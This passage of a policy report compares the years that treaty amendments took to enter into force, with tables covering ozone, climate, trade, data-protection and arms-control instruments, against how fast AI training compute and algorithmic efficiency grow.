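# How long treaty amendments take to enter into force, compared with how fast AI changes

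## What is being measured on each side of the comparison?

A treaty amendment is a formal change to the text of a treaty that is already in force. States use amendments to add substances to a list, tighten a limit or extend a rule to a new activity. An amendment does not bind any state when a conference agrees on its wording. It usually takes effect only after a set number of member states have each consented to it, and the wait has ranged from under two years to more than twenty.

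Artificial intelligence (AI) changes on a different timescale. Developers have trained their largest models with more and more computing power, and they keep finding methods that get more out of the same amount. If governments set a numerical limit on AI training in a treaty, they would probably have to revise it at some point, and the revision, like most other amendments, would have to wait for ratifications. Working out how much AI changes during that wait requires start and end dates for the legal process and a technical quantity whose growth can be measured.

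### How an amendment becomes law

A treaty usually sets out its own amendment procedure. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012), a practical guide for governments, describes the usual steps. A member state, or "party", sends a proposed text to the treaty's secretariat or to its depositary, the official or government that receives every formal act relating to the treaty. The Secretary-General of the United Nations is the depositary for more than 550 treaties. The other parties then receive the proposal. Under one protocol on disability rights, the Secretary-General also asks them whether they want a meeting to consider it, so a proposal can fail before anyone negotiates over it.

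If the parties take up a proposed amendment, they negotiate a text and adopt it at a conference or through an executive body of the treaty. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, for example, requires a two-thirds majority of the parties present and voting for adoption. Adoption fixes the wording but does not commit any state to follow it, even one that voted in favour.

The next steps then take place within each national government. The Ozone Secretariat's *Ratification of the Kigali Amendment* (2017) briefs governments on these steps for a 2016 amendment that phases down a family of refrigerant gases. Officials responsible for the subject approach the treaty unit, normally in the foreign ministry, and seek political authority to ratify. Parliament may have to consent or at least hear the case. The secretariat also advises governments to have their domestic laws ready first, because a state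 that becomes bound without them is in breach of the treaty from that day, and inadequate national legislation is not an excuse under international law.

Domestic approval doesn't count towards entry into force until the state deposits its instrument of ratification, a short document that the head of state, head of government or foreign minister usually signs. News reports tend to cover the earlier domestic decision. India's cabinet approved ratification of the Kigali Amendment on 18 August 2021, according to Lokmat Times' *Cabinet approves phase-down of hydrofluorocarbons to prevent climate change* (2021). India deposited its instrument 40 days later, on 27 September, according to the registration record in the United Nations' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2019). Some states deposit an "acceptance" or "approval" instead. The Ozone Secretariat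 notes that these forms came into use so that certain governments could avoid a constitutional requirement to ask parliament, but their legal effect is identical. This report uses "ratification" for all three.

The depositary counts the instruments until they reach the ratification threshold, which is the number or share of states that the treaty or the amendment requires. A fixed number stays the same when more states join the treaty, but a share can then require more ratifications. This is because the Secretary-General's practice, as the United Nations handbook describes it, is to count all current parties, including those that joined after adoption. For example, if a treaty has 100 parties and a three-quarters threshold, an amendment needs 75 ratifications on the day it is adopted, but 90 if 20 more states join the treaty.

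Reaching the threshold often starts a further waiting period. For example, an amendment to the Kyoto Protocol on climate change enters into force on the ninetieth day after the depositary has received acceptances from three quarters of the parties. Whole treaties have similar waiting periods. The agreement on biodiversity in the high seas met its conditions on 19 September 2025 and was due to enter into force 120 days later, on 17 January 2026, according to the United Nations depositary. When the waiting period ends, an amendment becomes binding on the states that have ratified it.

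### The default rules, and why consent matters

Where a treaty has no amendment clause, states rely on the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which codifies how states make, change and end treaties. States concluded the convention on 23 May 1969, and it entered into force on 27 January 1980, ten years and eight months later.

Article 39 allows the parties to amend a treaty by agreement, and applies to that agreement the same rules that govern the making of a treaty. Under Article 9, adopting the amendment requires the consent of all the states that drew it up, or of two thirds of those present and voting if they meet at an international conference. Under Article 24, the amendment enters into force in the manner and on the date it specifies. If it specifies neither, it enters into force only once every negotiating state has consented to be bound, so one slow parliament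 could hold up everyone. This default seldom applies because, according to the United Nations handbook, all the multilateral treaties that states now deposit with the Secretary-General specify when they enter into force.

Article 40 of the Vienna Convention covers amendments to treaties among many states. Every contracting state must receive notice of a proposed amendment and may help decide on and negotiate it. But under the article's fourth paragraph, the amending agreement does not bind an existing party that does not join it. This follows from the more general principle in Article 34 that a treaty creates no obligations for a state without its consent, and agreeing to the old text does not count as consent to a new one.

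The result can be two sets of rules under one treaty. If a treaty has three parties, A, B and C, and only A and B ratify an amendment that lowers a limit, the lower limit applies between A and B. The old text still governs C's dealings with each of them, because it is the only text both sides have accepted. If a fourth state, D, joins after the amendment has entered into force, it becomes a party to the amended treaty, and also to the unamended one in its dealings with C, unless it expresses a different intention.

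States can agree to a different rule, and some treaties provide that an amendment binds every party once enough of them have ratified it. Under the more usual rule, however, an amendment can be in force without binding the state whose conduct matters most. For a technology that a few countries dominate, which states ratify may matter more than how many do.

### Three dates that are easy to confuse

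The date an amendment "took effect" can mean the date it entered into force generally, the date it entered into force for a particular state, or the date a limit began to apply. The first two dates are the same for states that ratify early. For a state that ratifies after general entry into force, the amendment often enters into force a fixed number of days after the state deposits its ratification. If the amendment contains a timetable, the limit may begin to apply later still.

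The Kigali Amendment shows how far apart these dates can be. The parties adopted it on 15 October 2016. It entered into force in general on 1 January 2019 and for India on 26 December 2021, but India's first limit on consumption of the gases starts only in 2028. The Ozone Secretariat's text of *Decision XXVIII/2* places India in a group of ten countries with this later schedule. The delay after adoption was therefore about two, five or eleven years, depending on the date used. "First obligation" also needs a careful definition, because some duties begin before the limit does. The treaty text in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024) required a late ratifier such as India to license its imports and exports of the gases within three months of becoming bound.

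An amendment mostly does not apply to what happens before it enters into force. Under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not bind a party in relation to acts that took place before it entered into force for that party, unless the text shows a different intention. Article 18 provides a limited safeguard by requiring a state that has already consented not to defeat the agreement's object and purpose in the meantime. This duty lasts only as long as entry into force is not "unduly delayed", a phrase the convention does not define. States can also agree to apply an amendment provisionally before it enters into force.

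"Delay" here means the time from an amendment's adoption to its general entry into force. Both dates are public and exist for every completed amendment, so treaties in different fields can be compared. This measure excludes the negotiation before adoption, which can take years, and everything after entry into force, including late ratifications, phase-in schedules and enforcement. It therefore understates the time between noticing a problem and changing what people do about it. It can also overstate that time, because governments that legislate before they ratify may change behaviour at home before the amendment binds them.

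Pending amendments, which states have adopted but which are not yet in force, need separate treatment. Their final delay is unknown, but it will be at least as long as the time they have taken so far. Leaving them out would make the process look faster than it is, because the slowest cases are the most likely to be missing.

### The units of AI growth

The basic unit on the AI side of the comparison is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. Multiplying three pairs of numbers and adding up the results takes three multiplications and two additions, or 5 FLOP.

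Training compute is the total number of such operations used to train a model. During training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model performs well on examples. If a developer runs 1,000 chips for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), and each chip performs 10^15 operations a second throughout, the training compute is 1,000 × 10^15 × 8.64 million, or 8.64 × 10^24 FLOP. This total is different from a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second and has a nearly identical abbreviation, FLOP/s.

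Developers can also improve a model without more chips. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance, and it rises as methods and data improve. If reaching a certain test score took 8 × 10^24 FLOP last year and 2 × 10^24 this year, algorithmic efficiency has risen by a factor of four. The figure depends on the test, because a method that helps a lot with one task may do little for another.

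Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen starting date. If a developer uses three times as much training compute as a year ago, and efficiency has risen fourfold over that year, effective compute has grown by a factor of 12. This figure is an estimate that assumes efficiency gains at one scale of training carry over to another, which may not be true. It also measures input rather than what a model can do.

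The distinction matters for law because a compute threshold, the amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model, is normally a fixed number of FLOP. FLOP counts do not reflect gains in algorithmic efficiency, so as methods improve, developers can legally build more capable models just below the threshold.

Growth rates come in two forms, and it helps to be able to convert one into the other. If a quantity grows by a factor g each year, then after t years it has grown by g^t. It has doubled when g^t = 2, that is, when t = ln 2 / ln g, where ln is the natural logarithm. In months:

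doubling time = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

With g = 3, this gives 12 × 0.693 / 1.099, or about 7.6 months. The growth factors in the table are invented for illustration.

| Growth factor per year (g) | Doubling time | Growth over a 2-year delay | Growth over a 5-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20.5 months | 2.25 times | 7.6 times |
| 2 | 12 months | 4 times | 32 times |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 9 times | 243 times |
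| 4 | 6 months | 16 times | 1,024 times |

Dividing the delay by the doubling time gives the number of doublings during the delay. With a delay of 24 months and a doubling time of six months, there are four doublings, which gives the factor of 16 in the bottom row. A small error in the estimated rate of AI growth has little effect over two years but a large one over five, so it most affects conclusions about the slowest amendments. The formula also assumes steady growth. If the rate changes during the delay, total growth is the product of the yearly factors. For example, fourfold growth in one year and twofold growth in the next give a factor of eight.

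## How long have environmental, trade and data-protection amendments taken?

Ten amendments to environmental and trade treaties took between 1.6 and 30.6 years to enter into force. An eleventh, to a data-protection convention, was still not in force in June 2026, eight years after its adoption. Where the adopting conference lasted several days, the table uses its last day as the adoption date.

| Amendment | Adopted | Entered into force | Delay (years) | Ratification threshold |
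|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen Amendment (ozone layer) | 25 November 1992 | 14 June 1994 | 1.6 | 20 parties |
| London Amendment (ozone layer) | 29 June 1990 | 10 August 1992 | 2.1 | 20 parties |
| Montreal Amendment (ozone layer) | 17 September 1997 | 10 November 1999 | 2.1 | 20 parties |
| Kigali Amendment (refrigerant gases) | 15 October 2016 | 1 January 2019 | 2.2 | 20 parties |
| Beijing Amendment (ozone layer) | 3 December 1999 | 25 February 2002 | 2.2 | 20 parties |
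| Doha Amendment (climate) | 8 December 2012 | 31 December 2020 | 8.1 | 144 parties (three quarters) |
| TRIPS amendment (medicine patents) | 6 December 2005 | 23 January 2017 | 11.1 | Two thirds of World Trade Organization members |
| Aarhus Convention amendment (genetically modified organisms) | 27 May 2005 | 20 April 2025 | 19.9 | Three quarters of the parties |
| Basel Ban Amendment (hazardous waste) | 22 September 1995 | 5 December 2019 | 24.2 | 66 of the 87 parties at adoption (three quarters) |
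| CITES Gaborone amendment (wildlife trade) | 30 April 1983 | 29 November 2013 | 30.6 | 54 of the 80 parties at adoption (two thirds) |
| Convention 108 protocol (data protection) | 18 May 2018 | Pending in June 2026 | More than 8 | All parties or, after five years, 38 |

Half of the completed amendments in the table are to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out gases that damage the ozone layer, and their delays differ by at most about eight months. No completed amendment took between 2.2 and 8.1 years. The mean delay is 10.4 years, but only the TRIPS amendment took close to that long, so the mean would be a poor forecast for any particular treaty. These are well-documented cases rather than a random sample, so amendments in general may not split evenly between fast and slow.

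### Four ozone amendments and their missed targets

The parties to the Montreal Protocol gave their amendments a target date and a threshold of 20 ratifications. If 20 parties had ratified by the target date, the amendment would enter into force on that day. Otherwise it would enter into force on the ninetieth day after the twentieth ratification.

The London Amendment extended the protocol to more chlorofluorocarbons, carbon tetrachloride and the solvent methyl chloroform. Its target date for entry into force was 1 January 1992. South Africa's ratification, the twentieth, reached the United Nations on 12 May, and the amendment entered into force on 10 August, less than five months before its first limits were due to begin. An interim version of the amendment's fund for developing countries was already operating in 1991, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Ozone Timeline*. Tighter limits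 on gases already under the protocol also took effect in 1991, through "adjustments", which need no ratification.

The Copenhagen Amendment was the fastest in the table. According to the United Nations record, Canada became the twentieth party to ratify it on 16 March 1994, less than 16 months after its adoption.

The Montreal Amendment required governments to license imports and exports of the controlled gases. By its target date of 1 January 1999, only Canada, Chile, South Korea and Norway had deposited ratifications with the United Nations. The twentieth ratification followed on 12 August. President Bill Clinton's government supported the amendment, but he did not send it to the Senate for approval until 16 September 1999, almost exactly two years after its adoption, according to the U.S. Senate's *1997 Amendment to Montreal Protocol* (1999). The State Department told him that no new legislation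 was needed, because the Clean Air Act already gave the government the legal authority to carry out the amendment.

Clinton sent the Beijing Amendment to the Senate much sooner, in June 2000, less than seven months after the adoption date given in the U.S. Senate's *Amendment to Montreal Protocol* (2000). But the amendment entered into force no faster, on 25 February 2002, according to *The Beijing Amendment (1999)*, a page on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental treaties. That was almost 14 months after its target of 1 January 2001. The London Amendment had missed its target by seven months and the Montreal Amendment by ten, so even in this unusually quick treaty system, governments repeatedly expected ratification to go faster than it did.

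### The Kigali Amendment

The Kigali Amendment covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced many older ozone-damaging refrigerants but warm the climate. It phases HFCs down by more than 80 per cent over 30 years, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Story*. The parties discussed these gases for six years before agreeing in 2015 to work towards an amendment, which they adopted on 15 October 2016. The talks before adoption therefore took about three times as long as the delay in the table.

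Mali was the first party to ratify the Kigali Amendment, on 31 March 2017. By early November, 11 parties had ratified it, according to the dates in the Ozone Secretariat's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025). Ten more, including Germany and the United Kingdom, deposited their instruments between 13 and 17 November, just before a meeting of the parties opened on 20 November. On 17 November, Sweden and Trinidad and Tobago took the total past the threshold for entry into force, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2017).

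The amendment took 13 months to reach the ratification threshold, then waited another 13 and a half because its text did not allow it to enter into force before 1 January 2019. Under the ninety-day rule alone, it would have entered into force on 15 February 2018, 1.3 years after adoption. The 2.2-year delay therefore reflects the parties' choice of date more than the speed of ratification. The extra time allowed more governments to ratify, and 65 parties had done so by the day the amendment entered into force.

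The amendment's changes to the protocol's rules on trade with countries outside the agreement will take much longer than its other provisions, entering into force 16.2 years after adoption. According to the depositary notice from the United Nations, these changes needed 70 ratifications and could not enter into force before 1 January 2033. The amendment passed 70 ratifications in 2019, so only the fixed date still delays them.

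### The Basel Ban Amendment

The Basel Convention of 1989 controls shipments of hazardous waste between countries and originally allowed them under certain conditions. The Ban Amendment, which the parties adopted in Geneva on 22 September 1995, prohibits richer countries from sending hazardous waste to the rest of the world. These are the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the members of the European Union, and Liechtenstein. The ban covers waste sent for final disposal or for recovery of materials.

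Finland was the first country to ratify the amendment, on 5 September 1996. The United Nations' *Amendement à la Convention de Bâle* lists 61 ratifications by the end of 2005 and only three more over the following three years. One of those three was Montenegro taking over an earlier ratification when it became independent.

Many of the 61 ratifications came from countries that had joined the convention after 1995. After a dispute over how to count, the parties eventually decided that only ratifications from the 87 states that were parties at adoption would count, and that three quarters of those states, or 66, were needed. After that decision, *Ban Ratification Deposit Box*, a tally by the campaign group Basel Action Network, listed 51 ratifications that counted, 15 short of the threshold.

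Indonesia and Switzerland launched an initiative in 2011 to bring the amendment into force, and the convention's secretariat helped governments that were having difficulty ratifying it. Croatia deposited the last ratification needed on 6 September 2019, according to the UN record, and the amendment entered into force 90 days later. By then 98 parties had ratified it, 32 more than the threshold.

By the time the amendment entered into force, after 24.2 years, many richer countries had already banned waste exports on their own authority and many developing countries had banned imports, according to the Basel Convention secretariat's press release *Entry into force of amendment to UN treaty boosts efforts to prevent* (2019). Governments that agreed with the ban did not have to wait for the amendment, but until it entered into force they could not hold other countries to it.

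### Other delays of eight years or more

The Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol entered into force on the last day of the commitment period it created. It set a second round of emissions commitments for 2013 to 2020, and the parties adopted it on 8 December 2012, just over three weeks before that period began. It needed 144 acceptances, but almost five years later it had 95, according to IISD's *Doha Amendment Reaches 95 Ratifications*. Nigeria became the 144th country to ratify on 2 October 2020, hours before the deadline, according to Climate Home News' *Nigeria, Jamaica bring closure to the Kyoto Protocol era, in last-minute dash* (2020). After a ninety-day wait, the amendment took effect on 31 December 2020, the date given in the United Nations' *Doha Amendment to the Kyoto Protocol* (2020).

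Countries could still pursue their targets during those eight years, and the delay alone does not show that emissions rose because of it. But the amendment did not make the targets legally binding until the period they covered was almost over. Any rule with an end date carries this risk if its term runs from adoption rather than from entry into force.

The delay to the amendment of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, did less damage because a temporary waiver was already in place. Members agreed the waiver on 30 August 2003. It let countries export medicines made under a compulsory licence, which is a government's permission for a company to make a patented medicine without the patent owner's consent. The amendment made the waiver permanent, as the American Society of International Law explains.

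WTO members approved the amendment on 6 December 2005, and it became part of the TRIPS agreement on 23 January 2017, after two thirds of them had accepted it (WTO, *TRIPS and public health*). The WTO's director-general, Roberto Azevêdo, acknowledged that this had taken longer than expected and said that momentum had picked up in the previous two years (Intellectual Property Watch, 2017). The permanent rule took effect more than 13 years after the temporary waiver, which members could use in the meantime.

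The Gaborone amendment, which has the longest delay in the table, had a narrow, procedural purpose. It opened the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES), previously open only to states, to regional economic organisations such as the European Union. The parties adopted the text on 30 April 1983, and CITES's *Entry into force of the amendment to Article XXI* (2013) lists the acceptances in order.

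Thirty-three of the 54 states needed had accepted by November 1994. The next acceptance that counted towards the threshold was Canada's, more than four years later, in February 1999. Nearly four years also passed between Guyana's acceptance in 2007 and Panama's in 2011. Costa Rica's acceptance on 30 September 2013 completed the required two thirds, and the amendment entered into force 60 days later. By then, 43 states that had joined CITES after 1983 had also accepted, but their acceptances did not count towards the threshold.

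Delays can also vary widely between amendments to the same treaty. Before the Gaborone amendment, the CITES parties adopted another in Bonn on 22 June 1979, and it entered into force 7.8 years later, on 13 April 1987.

The last slow case is an amendment to the Aarhus Convention, which gives people rights to environmental information and a say in environmental decisions. The parties adopted the amendment on 27 May 2005 to extend public participation to decisions about releasing genetically modified organisms into the environment or putting them on the market. The United Nations' *Amendment to the Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* shows that 25 of the eventual 33 ratifications came within four and a half years, but the other eight took another 15 years.

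Ukraine's ratification on 20 January 2025 met the three-quarters threshold, and the amendment entered into force on 20 April. Had ratifications continued at their early pace, the process would have finished within a few years of 2009. Ratifications of the Gaborone and Basel amendments slowed similarly, so rapid early ratification is weak evidence that an amendment with a high threshold will enter into force soon.

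### A data-protection protocol that is still pending

The closest case to AI is the attempt to modernise Convention 108, a Council of Europe treaty that protects people when organisations process their personal data by computer. The Council, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the treaty for signature in 1981, before the web existed. Its Committee of Ministers adopted an amending protocol on 18 May 2018. Among other changes, the protocol gives people rights when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them.

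The protocol started with the hardest threshold in the table, because every party to the convention had to ratify it. But if it had not entered into force within five years of opening for signature, 38 ratifications would be enough, and it would then bind only the states that had ratified it. It opened for signature on 10 October 2018, so the lower threshold has applied since October 2023.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* lists nine ratifications around that date, between April and November 2023, from Argentina, Liechtenstein, Slovakia, Slovenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Switzerland, Portugal, Hungary and San Marino. Only three more states ratified in the next two and a half years. Greece and Monaco did so in March 2025, and Moldova on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). In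 mid-June 2026 the protocol was still short of 38 ratifications and not in force.

The data-protection protocol's delay so far is about the same as the Doha Amendment's, and its final delay will be longer. Many governments have since updated their own data-protection laws, so people are not necessarily still living under rules from 1981. But the protocol does not yet bind any state, even those that ratified it years ago. Its delay shows that ratification can be slow even when the technology is changing fast and states broadly agree on the need for rules, though one pending protocol is not enough to predict how an AI amendment would fare.

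### When the main states became bound

The Kigali Amendment entered into force before the United States, China or India had ratified it. Each became bound 90 days after depositing its ratification.

| State | Ratified the Kigali Amendment | Became bound | Years after adoption | Years after general entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 17 June 2021 | 15 September 2021 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| India | 27 September 2021 | 26 December 2021 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
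| United States | 31 October 2022 | 29 January 2023 | 6.3 | 4.1 |

The amendment entered into force generally after 2.2 years, but it took almost three times as long to bind the United States. Reductions for developed countries began in 2019, so for four years the United States had no obligation under the amendment to make them, whatever its own laws required. China and India also ratified late, but this mattered less because both became bound before their first limits on HFCs, which the amendment sets for 2024 in China and 2028 in India.

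The amendment had 155 parties in October 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/25*, and 169 two years later. Mauritania, Azerbaijan and Malta then deposited ratifications with the United Nations before the end of 2025, bringing the total to 172.

The general delay does not predict how long an amendment takes to bind the countries that matter most. China, Japan, the United States and Russia had all ratified the London Amendment by the time it reached its threshold, so it bound them from the day it entered into force. The Copenhagen Amendment had the same threshold, and its general delay was half a year shorter. It also bound the United States from the start, but India and China did not ratify it until 2003, and Russia did not until December 2005. The last of these large states became bound just over two years after the London Amendment was adopted, but more than 13 years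 after the Copenhagen Amendment was adopted.

By 2014, all 197 parties to the Montreal Protocol had ratified its four older ozone amendments. That was 24 years after the adoption of the London Amendment and almost 15 years after the adoption of the Beijing Amendment.

In May 2026, more than 30 years after the Basel Ban Amendment was adopted, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Basel Convention* listed no ratification from the United States, Japan, Canada, Australia, South Korea, New Zealand, India or Russia. China had ratified in 2001, Germany in 2002 and France in 2003, so all three were bound on the day the amendment entered into force. Mexico, an OECD member, ratified in 2022, and Brazil and Thailand in 2023.

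The absences of India and Russia matter less than the other six. The amendment restricts exports from OECD and EU members and Liechtenstein, so it would not ban exports from India or Russia even if they ratified it. The other six countries are OECD members, whose exports the amendment was meant to stop. The United States has never ratified the Basel Convention itself. Australia has been a party to the convention since 1992 but has not accepted the amendment, according to the Basel Action Network's *Country Status*, updated in April 2026.

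The Basel Convention's *Questions and Answers (Q&A) related the Ban Amendment* explains that an OECD country that has not consented to the amendment has no duty under it to stop exporting hazardous waste. However, the original convention allows any party to prohibit imports of waste for disposal, so a shipment from Japan can be illegal at its destination even though the amendment does not forbid Japan to send it.

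## How long have arms control and nuclear amendments and protocols taken?

Most of the treaties covered so far have dozens of parties, or well over a hundred. Arms control also includes agreements among far fewer states, some of them only between the United States and the Soviet Union. These smaller agreements include some of the fastest to enter into force, but also two of the slowest.

The table below includes amendments, added protocols and whole treaties, which are not strictly alike. An amendment changes rules that already bind its parties, while an added protocol puts new rules alongside the existing ones. Before a whole treaty enters into force, there is usually no earlier text to fall back on. For agreements between two states, the adoption date is the date their leaders signed. The table leaves out technical changes that need no ratification, such as changes to the Chemical Weapons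 Convention's lists of chemicals.

| Instrument | Type | Adopted | Entered into force | Delay (years) | Ratification threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New verification protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Replacement protocol | June 1990 | 11 December 1990 | 0.5 | Both parties |
| Flank Document (conventional forces in Europe) | Amendment | 31 May 1996 | 15 May 1997 | 1.0 | All 30 parties |
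| Protocol to the ABM Treaty (missile defence) | Amendment | 3 July 1974 | 24 May 1976 | 1.9 | Both parties |
| Conventional weapons convention, Article 1 (civil wars) | Amendment | 21 December 2001 | 18 May 2004 | 2.4 | 20 parties |
| Conventional weapons convention, Amended Protocol II (mines) | Amendment | 3 May 1996 | 3 December 1998 | 2.6 | 20 parties |
| Conventional weapons convention, Protocol IV (blinding lasers) | Added protocol | 13 October 1995 | 30 July 1998 | 2.8 | 20 parties |
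| Conventional weapons convention, Protocol V (unexploded weapons) | Added protocol | 28 November 2003 | 12 November 2006 | 3.0 | 20 parties |
| Nuclear material convention | Amendment | 8 July 2005 | 8 May 2016 | 10.8 | 102 of 152 parties (two thirds) |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | Whole treaty | 28 May 1976 | 11 December 1990 | 14.5 | Both parties |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Whole treaty | 3 July 1974 | 11 December 1990 | 16.4 | Both parties |
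| IAEA Statute, Article VI (board membership) | Amendment | 1 October 1999 | Pending in April 2026 | More than 26 | Two thirds of members (120 in 2025) |
| Adaptation Agreement (conventional forces in Europe) | Amendment | 19 November 1999 | Never | None | All 30 parties |

Seven of the ten completed entries took three years or less, and the other three took more than ten. Across both tables, no completed amendment took between 2.6 and 8.1 years.

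### Four conventional-weapons instruments

The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention is mostly a framework, and its protocols contain the rules on particular weapons. An amendment or new protocol enters into force six months after the twentieth state consents to it.

In December 1993 the parties asked the United Nations to call a conference to review the convention. Government experts met four times to prepare for it, according to the United Nations' *Final Document* (1996), and it opened in Vienna on 25 September 1995. On 13 October the conference adopted by consensus Protocol IV, which bans lasers designed to blind people permanently and forbids states to transfer them. But the delegates could not finish revising Protocol II, on mines and booby-traps, in those three weeks, and they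 needed two more sessions in Geneva before adopting the amended text on 3 May 1996. Counting from the request for a conference, the mines amendment took almost as long to negotiate as it later took to enter into force.

Amended Protocol II bans anti-personnel mines that standard equipment cannot detect, and it applies to civil wars as well as wars between states. The parties could not agree on a total ban on anti-personnel mines, which led to a separate treaty, the Ottawa Convention, according to *CCW Amended Protocol II*, a page from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs. The original Protocol II still applies to a few states that have not accepted the amended version. The amendment did not bind the Netherlands until 25 September 1999, almost ten months after its general entry into force, according to *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* in the Dutch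 government's treaty database.

The amendment to Article 1 extended the convention and all its existing protocols to civil wars. The United Nations Treaty Series' *Amendment to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions* (2004) lists the first 20 states to consent. Canada and the United Kingdom consented first, in July 2002, and Norway was the twentieth, on 18 November 2003. Ratification took 23 months from adoption, and the waiting period added six more.

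China was among those first 20 states, but Russia did not accept the amendment until January 2007 and the United States did not ratify it until January 2009, according to the United Nations depositary list. The United States took about three times as long to ratify the amendment as the amendment took to enter into force, much as it did with the Kigali Amendment.

Excluding the six-month wait, the four conventional-weapons instruments took 1.9 to 2.5 years to reach 20 ratifications, compared with 1.1 to 2.0 years for the five amendments to the Montreal Protocol. At that threshold, governments were only a little slower to ratify rules on weapons than rules on refrigerants and solvents. Among the weapons instruments, the two added protocols took slightly longer than the two amendments to existing text, though with only four cases this may be chance.

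### Nuclear amendments with a two-thirds threshold

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material originally covered material for peaceful use during international transport. The 2005 amendment extended it to nuclear facilities and to material that a country uses, stores or moves within its own borders. It also made nuclear smuggling and the sabotage of nuclear facilities offences under the convention. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the convention's depositary, called the amendment the most important unfinished business in nuclear security.

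The amendment took almost 11 years to enter into force, though few governments openly objected to protecting nuclear plants from terrorists. Two thirds of the convention's parties had to join it, and the number of parties kept growing. Nicaragua became the 102nd state to join on 8 April 2016, according to World Nuclear News' *Amendment to key security agreement enters into force* (2016), and the amendment entered into force 30 days later. The original convention was quicker, as states adopted it in 1979 and it entered into force in 1987.

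The amount of nuclear material in peaceful use rose by 70 per cent between 1999 and 2016, according to the IAEA, or about 3 per cent a year if growth was steady. The problem the amendment addressed therefore changed during the delay, but slowly enough that the 2005 text still fitted it in 2016.

World Nuclear News reported the agency's view that some countries had changed their laws before the amendment entered into force, but that the new duties to notify and cooperate with other countries could become fully operational only afterwards. On the day the amendment entered into force, 50 parties to the convention had still not joined it. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* has since listed 138 parties to the amendment, 36 more than it needed to enter into force in 2016.

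The other nuclear amendment is still pending. On 1 October 1999, the IAEA's General Conference approved a change to Article VI of the agency's Statute that would enlarge its Board of Governors from 35 seats to 43. The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025), the fourteenth progress report to the General Conference on the change, lists 68 acceptances as of June 2025, out of the 120 needed. Niger and Senegal have since brought the total to 70, according to *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* in the Dutch government's treaty database, which showed no entry into force at the end of April 2026.

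| Period | New acceptances of the Article VI amendment | Total at end of period |
|---|---|---|
| October 1999 to December 2004 | 41 | 41 |
| 2005 to 2009 | 9 | 50 |
| 2010 to 2014 | 10 | 60 |
| 2015 to 2019 | 2 | 62 |
| 2020 to 2024 | 5 | 67 |
| January 2025 to April 2026 | 3 | 70 |

More than half of the acceptances came in the first five years or so. After Colombia accepted the amendment in August 2014, no other state did until San Marino in June 2018. The pace has since picked up slightly, with seven acceptances recorded in the Dutch government's treaty database from the start of 2023 to April 2026. At that rate the remaining 50 would take almost 24 years, even if no new state joined the agency, and the total delay would be about half a century. A projection that long is unreliable, since a campaign could speed up acceptances, as happened with the Basel ban on waste exports. But nothing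 in the record suggests that the amendment will enter into force soon.

The United States, Russia, China and India are not on the list of acceptances. The amendment would still bind them if it entered into force. Under Article XVIII of the agency's Statute, which PolicyRisk's *22 U.S.C. § 2026* reproduces, an amendment takes effect for all members once two thirds of them have accepted it. A change in the size of a board could hardly apply to some members and not others. The rule stops powerful states from staying outside an amendment, but it also gives a state that dislikes the change a reason to discourage others from accepting it.

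Some of the missing acceptances are probably deliberate rather than the result of slow paperwork. *Amendment to article XIV, paragraph A, of the Statute*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, shows that many governments accepted the board amendment and a companion amendment on the agency's budget on the same day. Australia accepted the budget amendment in October 2014 but does not appear on the list for the board amendment.

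### Agreements among a few states

A treaty with only two parties does not have to wait for many parliaments to ratify it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles, entered into force a little over four months after the United States and the Soviet Union signed it. Its only amending protocol took five times as long.

The treaty had allowed each side two missile-defence areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. The protocol reduced this to one. The change was modest, since the Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow and the United States kept its site near Grand Forks, North Dakota. Each side could switch to the other kind of site once, with advance notice.

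President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the protocol to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on 3 July 1974. The Senate approved it 16 months later, on 10 November 1975, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Protocol to the Treaty Between the United States of America*. The president ratified it the following March. It entered into force on 24 May 1976, 23 months after signing, when the two governments exchanged instruments of ratification in Washington, as the United Nations Treaty Series' *Treaty Between the United States of America* (1977) records. By then the protocol had little practical effect on the American side, because the Grand Forks system went inactive in 1976.

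The treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) had 30 parties, yet it produced the fastest amendment in either table. The 1990 treaty limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons, with tighter limits in a "flank zone" that included the North Caucasus. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia argued that these limits left it with too few forces there. In 1996 it had 4,397 armoured combat vehicles in the zone against a limit of 1,380, according to Walkling's *CFE 'Flank' Accord Enters into Force; Senate Warns Russia on Deployments*.

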